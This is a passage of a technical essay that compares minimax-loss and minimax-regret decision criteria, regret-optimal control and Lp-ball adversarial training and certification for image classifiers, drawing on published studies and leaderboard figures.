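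The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this behaviour. In Savage's retelling, it is like a customer who was going to buy chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and asks for duck. Savage agreed that a rule that behaves this way cannot be selecting the best option. He replied that nobody claimed it did, and that it was a rule of thumb for people who either reject personal probabilities or find their own too vague to use.

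He also gave an interpretation under which the reversal is reasonable. It applies to a group that must act together and whose members want the same things but disagree about the facts. Each member takes the place of a state, and the regret is what the group gives up in that member's opinion. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken may well settle on duck after learning that goose is available, because the members who prefer goose would now give up more by having chicken. This defends the rule for committees, but the shopkeeper is one person, and the new contract gives her no information about the chance of a flood.

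By the 1972 edition, Savage had lost faith in the rule even as a compromise. The new preface, dated June 1971, lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had once hoped to justify.

### When regret and loss lead to the same choice

After the new contract arrived, the shopkeeper had three options, and her lowest possible loss was 0 in a flood (with the new contract) and 0 without one (with no insurance). Every regret therefore equalled the corresponding loss, so her minimax regret choice was the same as her minimax loss choice.

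In general, suppose that the best attainable loss is the same number $m$ in every state. Then for every option $d$

$$R(d,s) = L(d,s) - m \quad\text{for all } s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \max_s R(d,s) = \max_s L(d,s) - m.$$

Each option's worst regret equals its worst loss minus a constant that is the same for every option. Subtracting this constant doesn't change how the options rank, so the options with the smallest worst regret are exactly those with the smallest worst loss. The same argument applies to expected losses, so it also covers randomised options.

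Savage gave the case $m = 0$ as an exercise. Wald regarded such problems as typical, and Savage thought the idea of regret was Wald's until Wald told him otherwise.

Replacing loss with regret therefore gains nothing in a problem where someone who knew the state could always do equally well. Estimating a probability is one of them. Let a coin land heads with unknown probability $p$, and let the loss be the squared error of the estimate. Anyone who knew $p$ could state it exactly, so the best attainable loss is 0 for every $p$. After $n$ tosses, the natural estimate is the share of heads. The minimax estimate, under either criterion, moves this share towards 1/2 by the fraction $1/(1+\sqrt n)$ of the distance. The expected losses are

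$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} \ \text{ for the share of heads}, \qquad \frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt n)^2}\ \text{ for the minimax estimate}.$$

With $n = 100{,}000$ the minimax estimate has a lower expected loss than the share of heads only if $p$ lies within 0.04 of 1/2, and then by at most about 0.6%. At $p = 0.6$ its expected loss is 3.5% higher, and at $p = 0.8$ it is 55% higher. Savage thought that people with good judgement would normally prefer the share of heads. The minimax estimate is too cautious because it protects against the value of $p$ that is hardest to estimate, and minimising regret instead of loss does not reduce that caution.

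### Axioms that separate the two criteria

Both criteria react to changes that look irrelevant, but to different ones. Suppose the government promises 100 to every flooded shop, insured or not. In a flood, the shopkeeper now loses nothing if she is uninsured and gains 1 if she is insured. Her worst loss is now 0 without insurance and 99 with it, so if she minimises her worst loss, she cancels her insurance because of a payment she would receive either way. Her regrets don't change, because the grant lowers every loss in the flood column by the same 100, which cancels when one loss is subtracted from another.

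John Milnor included properties of this kind in "Games against Nature" (1954), which characterised several decision criteria by the axioms they satisfy. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the approach further back to Leonid Hurwicz, who took his axioms from a discussion paper by Chernoff. In the table, "equal weights" means choosing the option with the lowest average loss over all states.

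| Change to the problem | Minimax loss | Minimax regret | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every option gains the same amount in one state | Can reverse the choice | No effect | No effect |
| A new option, which nobody takes, becomes available | No effect | Can reverse the choice | No effect |
| One state splits into several with identical losses | No effect | No effect | Can reverse the choice |

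Chernoff's own axioms led him to equal weights, a result he disliked so much that he held back publication for some years. The last row shows the problem. If "flood" and "no flood" count as one state each, going uninsured has an average loss of 50, against 99 for insuring. If a flood in each of the next hundred hours counts as a separate state, the average loss from going uninsured rises to 99.01, so the shopkeeper insures. Her choice changes even though she has only described floods in more detail and learned nothing new about them.

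Minimax regret also satisfies the independence condition of expected utility theory, which minimax loss violates. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the shopkeeper gets the option she picked or a fixed contract that costs 0 in a flood and 200 otherwise. Her expected losses are then 50 and 100 if she picked no insurance, and 49.5 and 149.5 if she picked insurance. No insurance now has the smaller worst loss, so a coin toss unrelated to floods has reversed the minimax loss choice. The regrets are all halved, so the minimax regret choice stays the same.

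Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight desirable properties and noted that none of the usual criteria has all of them. An iterated form of minimax regret does, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions, and counterexamples show that the conditions are needed. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treated menu dependence as evidence about the chooser. Someone who minimises expected loss under a single probability distribution never shows it, so menu dependence can be a sign that a person's uncertainty cannot be described by one such distribution. This makes menu dependence easier to understand, but it does not settle Chernoff's question of whether a careful person should accept it.

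### Can a worst-case statistician learn from data?

Savage's main objection to minimax loss was to how it treats evidence. He called the criterion "utterly untenable for statistics" and gave the example of deciding whether to replace a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it means a loss of 1 in either state. Using it means a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound.

| | Defective | Sound |
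|---|---|---|
| Replace: loss | 1 | 1 |
| Use: loss | 10 | −1 |
| Replace: regret | 0 | 2 |
| Use: regret | 9 | 0 |

The minimax loss choice is to replace the ladder. Suppose the owner can test it first. If the ladder is defective, the loss is at least 1, and it is exactly 1 only if the owner replaces the ladder after every result that a defective ladder can produce. If a defective ladder can pass the test, the owner therefore replaces the ladder no matter how many tests it passes. Even an infallible test is not worth paying for, because the worst loss is still 1.

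Under minimax regret, the test has value. Without it, the owner's best option is to use the ladder with probability 2/11, which gives a worst-case expected regret of 1.64. Following the result of a test that errs 5% of the time in each direction cuts this to 0.45, so the owner would pay 1 for the test.

Savage's game with three coins shows that regret can also be the more careful criterion. Either two of the coins are pennies and one is a dime, or the reverse, and the player must guess the odd coin's denomination. The player pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives 20 if it is a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and inspecting one coin costs 1. The tax and the bonus don't depend on the guess, so they don't affect the regret. Guessing by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of 4. Inspecting a coin at random and guessing that the odd one is of the other kind is wrong one time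 in three, so its expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or 3.67. Savage proved that no strategy has a lower worst regret. A player who minimises the worst loss instead always guesses "penny" without inspecting any coin, because the loss is at least 10 when the odd coin is a penny, and this guess never loses more than 10.

In 1951 Savage called the minimax loss rule "ultra-pessimistic" for such reasons. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, replied that the minimax regret rule has the same flaw. He gave an example in which someone who minimises the worst regret ignores evidence, while someone who minimises the worst loss doesn't. He also proved that, for every payoff table with at least three states, there is an experiment that the minimax rule leaves unused, whether the table contains losses or regrets.

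For example, suppose a patient has infection X, Y or Z. A drug is right for X and Y, rest is right for Z, and the wrong treatment has a regret of 1. Without a test, the doctor's best strategy is to toss a coin, which gives a worst expected regret of 1/2. A laboratory offers a test that always detects Y but cannot tell X from Z. If the patient has X or Z, the doctor still does not know which treatment is right, so the worst expected regret remains 1/2, and any fee adds to it. The doctor therefore declines the test, even though it would identify the right treatment for every patient with Y. Savage had shown that any relevant observation lowers the worst regret if the least favourable probabilities are unique and give every state a positive probability. Here they are not unique, because Z has probability 1/2 and the other 1/2 can be divided between X and Y in any way.

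Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, defended regret by observing that in some problems, such as the ladder, a person who minimises the worst loss has no reason to pay for any experiment, whereas there is always some possible experiment that a person who minimises the worst regret would pay for, unless one option is best in every state. An infallible test is enough, since it brings the worst regret down to zero. Sadler also pointed out that people who use probabilities sometimes decline relevant experiments. Someone who is 90% sure that the drug is right would still be 86% sure after an unfavourable result from a test that is correct 60% of the time, and so has no reason to buy the test.

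The first observation shows a difference between the criteria. The second is weaker than it looks, because a person with probabilities declines the test when the result could not change the decision, whereas the doctor declines a test whose result could change it, and would do so even if four patients in five had Y. Parmigiani's theorem still holds. Sadler's answer shows that someone minimising maximum regret declines some informative experiments, while someone minimising maximum loss may decline all of them.

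### Choosing a treatment after a small trial

Medical trials give the dispute practical weight. Manski considers a planner who knows the success rate $\alpha$ of the current treatment but not the rate $\beta$ of a new one, and who has a trial with $N$ patients on the new treatment. A rule assigns a fraction of the population to the new treatment after each possible number of successes. If $e(\beta)$ is the average fraction over repeated trials, the expected success rate is

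$$\alpha + (\beta - \alpha)\,e(\beta).$$

Suppose the current treatment has a known success rate $\alpha$ and the new one has an unknown success rate $\beta$. If the new treatment might be worse, any rule that ever adopts it can push the expected success rate below $\alpha$. The worst-case choice is therefore to keep the current treatment whatever the trial finds, even if every patient on the new one recovers. Regret is $|\beta - \alpha|$ times the expected fraction of people who get the inferior treatment. Manski finds that the minimax regret rule is close to following the trial, adopting the new treatment if its success rate in the trial is above $\alpha$.

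Some arithmetic for $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten trial patients shows how much the rules differ.

| Rule | Worst regret, in percentage points of success |
|---|---|
| Keep the current treatment | 50 |
| Give each treatment to half the population, without a trial | 25 |
| Adopt the new treatment after nine or ten successes | 19 |
| Adopt it after six or more successes, and split the population after five | 2.7 |

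The rule requiring nine successes is the conventional one-sided significance test at the 5% level. Manski observes that the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process, which compares a new drug with an existing one or a placebo, has institutionalised such tests. Regret counts a patient harmed by a bad new drug the same as a patient denied a good one, and the table shows how much a significance test gives up on that basis. A regulator may have reasons to weigh the two differently, so the table doesn't prove that regulators should drop these tests.

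Manski reports a result by Stoye that the minimax regret rule uses no data when treatment may depend on a continuous characteristic, such as a patient's exact blood pressure, and the planner assumes nothing about how patients with different values resemble one another. Nobody in the trial has precisely the new patient's blood pressure, so in the worst case the trial is uninformative about that patient. The planner can avoid this by ruling out some states, such as those in which success rates jump between neighbouring values, much as control engineers did with Δ.

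### Controllers that compete with a clairvoyant

Since about 2020, control theorists have applied regret to disturbances such as gusts. Two designs were already standard. The average-case or $H_2$ controller minimises the expected cost under random disturbances, as LQG does, and the worst-case or $H_\infty$ controller minimises the largest cost per unit of disturbance energy. Goel and Hassibi (2021) note in *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control* that either can perform arbitrarily badly against disturbances outside the class it was designed for.

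Their comparator is a clairvoyant controller that knows the entire sequence of disturbances in advance. No one can build it, but its cost is a lower limit on the cost of every real controller. *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* (2020) derives its commands in closed form. At each moment, the clairvoyant issues the command of the $H_2$ controller plus a correction for the disturbances still to come. Write $J(K,w)$ for the cost of controller $K$ under the disturbance sequence $w$, and $J_o(w)$ for the clairvoyant's cost. The regret-optimal controller solves

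$$\min_K \max_{w \ne 0} \frac{J(K,w) - J_o(w)}{\|w\|_2^2},$$

where $K$ can use only the disturbances that have occurred so far. *Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (2021) gives the aim as balanced performance across all disturbances, whether random or adversarial.

An $H_\infty$ controller guarantees $J \le \gamma^2\|w\|^2$, which sets the same limit for every disturbance of a given energy. A regret-optimal controller guarantees $J \le \gamma^2\|w\|^2 + J_o(w)$, with its own smallest $\gamma$. Suppose, for illustration, that the clairvoyant controller's $J_o$ per unit of energy is 90 for a slow gust and 1 for a fast vibration. An $H_\infty$ controller with a limit of 100 may have a $J$ of up to 100 per unit of energy in both cases. A controller with a worst regret of 15 may reach 105 in the gust but no more than 16 in the vibration, so its limit is slightly higher for the gust and much lower for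 the vibration. If $J_o$ per unit of energy were the same for every disturbance, the regret $J - J_o$ would differ from $J$ by a constant multiple of $\|w\|^2$, and the two designs would coincide, as the agreement proof implies.

Engineers can compute the controller with existing tools. For a linear plant with quadratic costs, $J_o(w) = w^\top C w$ for some matrix $C$. Goel and Hassibi choose a trial value of $\gamma$ and factor

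$$\gamma^2 I + C = F^{*}F,$$

where $F$ is causal, meaning that its output at any moment depends only on the past and present. With the new variable $w' = Fw$, the regret guarantee becomes $J < \|w'\|^2$, which is an ordinary $H_\infty$ requirement for a modified plant. Standard formulas either return a controller or show that none exists, and repeated halving of the interval finds the smallest workable $\gamma$. The modified plant has twice as many state variables as the original.

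Goel and Hassibi compared the designs on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end, over 100 time steps. Because the pendulum is nonlinear, each controller used a linear approximation that was updated at every step. Under random Gaussian pushes, the $H_2$ controller had the lowest cost, as expected, with the regret-optimal controller close behind and well ahead of the $H_\infty$ controller. When the push followed a sawtooth pattern, the regret-optimal controller had about a tenth of the $H_\infty$ controller's cost and also beat the $H_2$ controller. Under two rapid sine waves, its cost was close to that of the clairvoyant controller and about a hundredth of the $H_\infty$ controller's.

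The sine waves favour the regret-optimal design because they reverse so quickly that the pendulum hardly moves. A clairvoyant controller's cost is therefore small, which is when the regret guarantee is tightest. By definition, no controller has better worst-case performance in the linear model than the $H_\infty$ controller, but none of the four disturbances was its worst case. The comparison shows how much performance a worst-case design gives up in ordinary conditions, on one small system. Goel and Hassibi's filter, the counterpart for estimating a hidden signal, had about half the squared error of the standard extended Kalman filter when the disturbances were sinusoidal, but a larger error when they were Gaussian.

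A clairvoyant comparator removes the menu dependence that Chernoff objected to. The clairvoyant's cost does not depend on which controllers an engineer considers, so a new candidate cannot change the ranking of the others. But the designer has to choose the comparator. Researchers in online learning usually compare a controller with the best member of a fixed family, such as those that multiply the current state by a constant matrix. Regret against a family is never larger than regret against the clairvoyant. When the controller sees only noisy measurements, there is no single natural clairvoyant. *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (2020) shows that no non-causal controller then beats all others for every disturbance, and uses the one that is best on average. *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (2023) states the problem for any comparator the designer chooses.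 Two engineers who choose different comparators can get different controllers for the same plant.

All of this assumes an exact model of the plant, with the disturbance as the only uncertainty. *Robust Regret Optimal Control* (2023) uses a guarantee with two adjustable numbers,

$$J(K,w) < \gamma_d^2\,\|w\|^2 + \gamma_J^2\,J_o(w).$$

Setting $\gamma_J$ to 0 gives the worst-case design, and setting it to 1 gives the regret-optimal one. A controller meets the guarantee if and only if a certain closed loop is stable and its largest singular value peaks below 1. Performance targets in μ analysis have the same form, so an engineer can add the known structure of the plant errors as further blocks of Δ and test the guarantee with those errors included, provided the clairvoyant's costs come from the modelled plant.

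## The Lp ball as an uncertainty set: how far the comparison with control holds

Like the unstructured sets of control engineering, the $L_p$ ball of adversarial training limits the size of a change but not its pattern. Control engineers won back performance by describing the errors more exactly. Anyone who wants to do the same for image classifiers needs three premises:

1. The ball is an unstructured set, larger than the set of perturbations that matter.
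2. Training against the larger set costs performance.
3. A structured set would recover that performance without losing protection.

The first two are partly true. The third depends on a fact about the attacker that the defender often cannot count on.

### Images in the ball whose label has changed

Adversarial training makes sense only if the right answer is the same throughout the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether it is on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For each of 100 test digits, they slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits and picked the closest one. They then altered the test digit towards that image, changing no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor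 that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

| Largest change to a pixel | Automated alterations that changed the label | Hand-made alterations that changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used the smaller radius to train their digit classifier. For the larger one, another group had proved that its classifier gives the original label to at least 87% of test digits, whatever the attacker does within the ball. On the 100 automated images, this classifier kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it covers only agreement with the original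 label, which was wrong for many of these images.

Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain how a classifier can be robust to changes that turn one digit into another and still do well on the test set. Let the class $z$ be +1 or −1. People judge the class by a first feature, $x_1 = z/2$. A second feature, $x_2$, equals $z$ for nearly every example in the curated dataset but is close to random outside it. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of $x_1$ but not of $x_2$. A classifier that has to withstand this attacker must therefore ignore $x_1$, which defines the class, and use $x_2$, which merely correlates with it in the dataset. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be such a feature. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well and survives noise of size 0.4, though a thick pen would also change it.

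A radius of 0.4 is very large, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square. The usual radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that even at this radius some attacked images no longer fit their labels. They trained a network that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard group of four attacks. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images failed this test, and in 39% of them most of the three people chose the same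 wrong class as the network.

There were only three raters, all from the research team, and CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to make out even without an attack. But the raters' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so the attack caused most of their errors. The number of invalid images also depends on which network the attacker targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks designed against robust networks fooled people more easily, so invalid images may become a more visible problem as classifiers improve.

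Invalid images account for a minority of the network's failures on CIFAR-10. They make up about 7% of the test set. The other 1,902 failures, 72% of the total, were on images that the raters could still recognise. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

### Real changes outside the ball

The $L_p$ ball also leaves out many changes that real attackers use. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, patches that make a car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit, and ads that an ad-blocker fails to recognize. It also mentions rotations and translations, which usually leave the label unchanged but do not form an $L_p$ ball.

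A larger radius does not help. Shifting a white stroke on a black background by its own width changes some pixels from 0 to 1, so an $L_\infty$ ball must have a radius of 1 to include the shift. A ball that large contains every possible image, including the grey square. The $L_2$ norm has a similar weakness. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph that are the same $L_2$ distance from the original. One has faint random noise, and in the other a pineapple has replaced the bird.

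They also show that no choice of radius solves the problem. A distance is aligned with human judgement if, for every image, all images with the same label are closer than all images with a different label. If a distance is not aligned, some image $x$ is closer to an image $x_2$ with a different label than to an image $x_1$ with the same label. Every ball around $x$ then either includes $x_2$ or leaves out $x_1$.

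| Change to an image | Inside the usual $L_\infty$ ball? | Does the label stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise across the whole picture | Yes | Yes |
| Grey strokes that turn a 3 into a 5 | Yes, on MNIST at 0.4 | No |
| A small rotation or shift | Usually not | Yes |
| A sticker on a stop sign | No | Yes |

A control engineer's unstructured set contains all the real errors if its bound is large enough, so the design can err only by being too cautious. The $L_p$ ball doesn't contain all the real changes to images. A classifier trained on it can keep labeling an image a 3 after it has been changed into a 5, and still have no protection against a sticker. Making the ball smaller reduces the first problem but makes the second worse.

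The unwanted members of the two sets also differ in kind. A control engineer excludes a leak between two separate motors because it cannot happen, and guarding against it wastes some performance. In the Lp ball, the unwanted changes can happen, since a person can turn a 3 into a 5 with a pencil. Requiring the classifier to keep answering "3" is wrong, and meeting that requirement produces errors. The first premise therefore holds for part of the ball, but it doesn't follow that the ball is a safe set that is larger than necessary.

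### What robustness costs in accuracy

The second premise is easier to check, because researchers publish how well their robust models classify ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) of 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The ordinary models had the same architecture where possible, but for about half of the robust models Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used a similar one. CIFAR-100 contains photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but sorted into a hundred classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

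| Test | Loss of clean accuracy, exact matches only | Loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Mean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ radius 8/255 | 7.9 points | 7.6 points | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ radius 0.5 | 4.0 points | 3.5 points | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ radius 8/255 | 14.0 points | 17.5 points | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ radius 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 46.7% |

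Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of retraining the models, so small differences mean little. But the loss of accuracy is clear, since only two of the robust models that had an ordinary counterpart outperformed it, each by 0.4 points.

The averages include models from 2018 onwards, and defenders of adversarial training reply that more data and larger networks are shrinking the loss. The RobustBench leaderboard, as it stood in April 2026, supports them. It lists several models with the WideResNet-28-10 architecture. An ordinary one classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and none under attack. A robust one from 2019 gets 89.69% without attack and 59.53% under attack. A 2023 version, trained with 20 million synthetic images, gets 92.44% and 67.31%, which cuts the loss of clean accuracy from 5.1 points to 2.3. The best entry on the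 leaderboard, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy.

That is only 1.1 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but the robust network is much larger. Compared with the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, the loss is 5.8 points. As with regret, the size of the loss depends on the comparator, and nobody has published results for the most useful one, an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same data. On CIFAR-100 the loss is large with any comparator. The most robust model on the leaderboard has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% accuracy under attack, while the best ordinary model has 96.08% clean accuracy.

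These are the current records, although according to Bunzel the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Later papers report modest progress. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the clean accuracy of a robust ImageNet model from 64.02% to 65.48% and slightly improved its accuracy under attack. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a better balance of the two than nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100, all with a small network. One of those methods, published in 2023, reached 52.1% clean accuracy and 24.3% under attack.

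Can scale close the gap? Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. $E$ remains however large both become. In their full formula, $B$ and $E$ also fall as the synthetic images become more realistic. With perfectly realistic images, they predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. This extrapolates to more than a hundred million times the compute of their best model, so the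 exact figure deserves little trust. But it does suggest that scale alone will not be a practical solution.

Their estimate for people is also about 90%. It assumes that people would recognise every image the network got right, and adds the raters' average score on the rest. The attacks were designed to fool the network, so people might do worse against attacks aimed at them. The agreement between the two figures is suggestive but partly a coincidence, because it depends on what each calculation leaves out.

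For the argument from control to hold, however, the accuracy lost to robustness must come from the part of the ball that doesn't matter. One sign that it does is a preliminary finding by Bartoldson and colleagues that attacks during training also produce images that no longer fit their labels, so the network learns partly from mislabelled examples. A weaker sign is that a network trained on CIFAR-10 loses less accuracy with the $L_2$ ball of radius 0.5 than with the usual $L_\infty$ ball. The $L_2$ ball lets an attacker change one colour value by half its range, but an attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally can move each by only 2.3/255. Neither ball contains the other, so this comparison doesn't show that removing part of a set reduces the loss of accuracy.

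Other evidence conflicts with this. On MNIST, the robust classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested all had 99% clean accuracy, the same as the undefended one, even though their balls contained digits with changed labels. The excess in the balls led only to wrong answers on altered digits. Part of the loss in clean accuracy can also be recovered without changing the uncertainty set. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one and has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% under attack. Its clean accuracy is 7.9 points higher than that of the most robust single network and its accuracy under attack is 0.9 points lower, though it also uses additional training data.

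There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the ball itself forces a loss of accuracy. Some earlier papers argued that accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict, but Mangal and colleagues object that one well-known proof assumes overlapping classes, so that two nearly identical images can have different correct labels. Suppose instead that any two natural images of different classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. The balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them then don't overlap, and a classifier can give every point in a ball the label of the image at its centre. This classifier makes no mistakes on natural images and is robust throughout each ball. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard datasets meet the condition.

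This shows that a perfect robust classifier exists, but not that training can find it with the available data and computing power. It does make it more likely that the lost accuracy is due to the difficulty of learning. Ordinary classifiers use many faint patterns that each help a little but can be erased by a small perturbation. A network that cannot rely on these patterns needs stronger ones, which are harder to learn. If an attacker can erase the faint patterns, any realistic uncertainty set must include the perturbations that do so, and a structured set that includes them would not recover the accuracy lost to them.

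### What licenses a structured set

A control engineer who makes Δ diagonal is relying on a fact about the machine, such as that two motors have separate shafts. That fact will stay true in flight and in the factory unless someone rebuilds the machine. The engineer can be mistaken about it, but no adversary is searching for the mistake.

An attacker keeps to one form of perturbation only if something prevents the use of others. At a gate that recognises faces with its own camera, an attacker can choose glasses and clothes and print any pattern on them, but cannot edit the image file directly. An uncertainty set of arbitrary patterns on the glasses, seen from various angles and in various light, is then reasonable because having to go through the camera rules out most other perturbations. If the company later lets people send in photographs from their phones, the attacker can alter any pixel,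 and the set no longer describes what the attacker can do, even though the classifier and its test results are unchanged.

The attacker's own aims can also impose a structure. Someone who wants an advertisement to get past an ad-blocker still needs readers to see it, so changes that make it unreadable are useless. The $L_p$ ball originally had a similar justification. Researchers limited perturbations to a small ball so that people wouldn't notice them, but an attacker needs to avoid notice only where a person looks at the image and would object. Nobody inspects the images that a car's camera sends to its software, and drivers pass stop signs with stickers on them every day. As Mangal and colleagues put it, critics find the ball too weak because real attackers don't stay inside it, and too strong because it gives the attacker complete control over every input value.

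An example with invented accuracies shows why an unjustified uncertainty set does more harm against an attacker than against a machine. Suppose a defender trains one classifier against perturbations in the Lp ball and another against stickers.

| Classifier | Clean images | Faint noise | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ball | 88% | 60% | 30% |
| Trained on stickers | 92% | 5% | 60% |

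If the attacker can use only stickers, the structured set raises clean accuracy by 4 points and doubles accuracy under attack. If the attacker can also add noise, accuracy under attack falls from 30% to 5%, because the attacker switches to whichever method works best. If the noise were a random fault, the defender could weigh the 5% by how often noise occurs, but an attacker uses noise precisely because the defender left it out of the set. The defender can include both methods in the set, but guarding against each will then reduce performance.

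Tramèr and colleagues prove that defining the set by its purpose, as all the changes that leave the label alone, rather than by a list, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If someone had a distance perfectly aligned with human judgement, a program could classify any new image correctly by copying the label of the closest labelled example, as long as there was one example of each class. A learned measure of similarity doesn't avoid the difficulty because, as Mangal and colleagues point out, an attacker could fool the classifier and the similarity model at once.

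This differs from control, where the engineer can write down the equation for a spring without first solving the control problem, and the equation determines where the errors enter. For images, a defender can specify families of changes, such as rotations up to a given angle or patches up to a given size, and argue for each based on what the attacker has access to. The third premise may then be true for one system and false for another with the same classifier.

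### The case for Lp robustness and certification

Mangal and colleagues defend the ball against these objections, first by arguing that robustness within it is a minimum requirement. If noise that people cannot see changes a classifier's answer, then the classifier is using something other than what people recognise in the image, and nobody should rely on it where security matters. This argument doesn't require the ball to contain every attack.

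The evidence from CIFAR-10 supports this defence at moderate radii. The best network in April 2026 still failed on 1,902 images that were within 8/255 of the original and that the raters could recognise, so it did not meet the minimum requirement. Faulty labels explain only part of the shortfall. The defence is weaker at a radius where labels change, as on MNIST at 0.4, because robustness there is not required and can do harm. It is also weaker where an attacker cannot alter individual pixels, as at the gate with its own camera. Resistance to pixel noise is still some evidence about how the classifier works in that case, but it isn't a minimum requirement, because the attacker tests something different.

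A second defence is that work on the ball is useful even if the ball is the wrong set, partly because its methods carry over to other sets. An image's rotations do not form a ball, but a limit on the angle is an interval, which is a ball in one dimension. Researchers have applied the same tools to the parameters of rotations and other transformations. Mangal and colleagues also cite studies in which $L_p$ robustness improved robustness to other changes, made networks easier to reuse on new tasks and made their predictions easier to interpret. These side benefits may not extend to the particular attack a defender is worried about.

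The strongest argument for the ball is that its definition is exact enough for mathematical proof. Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out that an untried attack will break it, and the RobustBench leaderboard has many examples. It lists four published defences whose accuracy under attack turned out to be below 2%. Another method seemed to hold the CIFAR-10 record at 75.28%, but its accuracy fell to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, which is lower than that of the network it was meant to improve. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within the radius can change the answer for a given image, so the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding attacks.

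One way to certify uses the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Let $m$ be the lead of the highest class score over the second highest, and let $K$ be the most by which this lead can fall per unit of distance. No perturbation smaller than

$$r = \frac{m}{K}$$

can then change the answer. If the lead is 3 and $K$ is 10, the answer is safe within a distance of 0.3. Since $K$ is the same for every image, the developers compute it once after training, and checking a new image takes one division. Exact certification of an arbitrary network is much slower, because the problem is NP-complete. Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods for already trained networks could need up to five minutes per image on a small network, and settled only up to 80% of the images.

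The simple check can be far too cautious. Developers usually bound $K$ by multiplying the limits for the separate layers, although there may be no single perturbation that stretches every layer as much as possible. If each of ten layers has a bound 20% too high, the product is too high by a factor of 6.2, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor. Stein's condition in control has the same flaw when specifications aren't round. But a developer can train a network so that the bound is tight, whereas an engineer cannot redesign an aircraft to make a stability test more accurate. Mangal and colleagues cite a proof that, if the classes are far enough apart, there is an accurate and robust classifier with a radius exactly equal to $m/K$. They admit that such a function may be hard to learn.

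So far, networks certified at the usual radius have had low clean accuracy. RobustBench gives a provable figure for only one CIFAR-10 entry, a small network from 2020. Its proven accuracy within 8/255 is 32.24%, and it reaches 32.64% against actual attacks, so the proof is almost exact, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. More recent work with Lipschitz constants has raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than half within a few years, but its standard radius is 36/255 in the $L_2$ norm, less than a third of the 0.5 that uncertified defences use.

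For a certificate to guarantee accuracy, its assumption about labels must also be true. Mangal and colleagues prove that the share of test images a network both classifies correctly and certifies is a lower bound on its accuracy under every attack in the ball. The theorem assumes that classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart and that the correct label stays the same within $\varepsilon$ of every natural image. The hand-made MNIST digits violate the second assumption, which is how a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% could agree with people on only 12% of them. A defender relying on a certificate should therefore have people label images at the edge of the ball before choosing the radius, including images deliberately altered to change the label.

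## Structured perturbation sets in adversarial training

If labels change inside the ball, a defender can shrink its radius or change the shape of the set. The effect of a new shape is easiest to see for a linear classifier, where the worst perturbation has a formula.

### What the shape of the set does to a linear classifier

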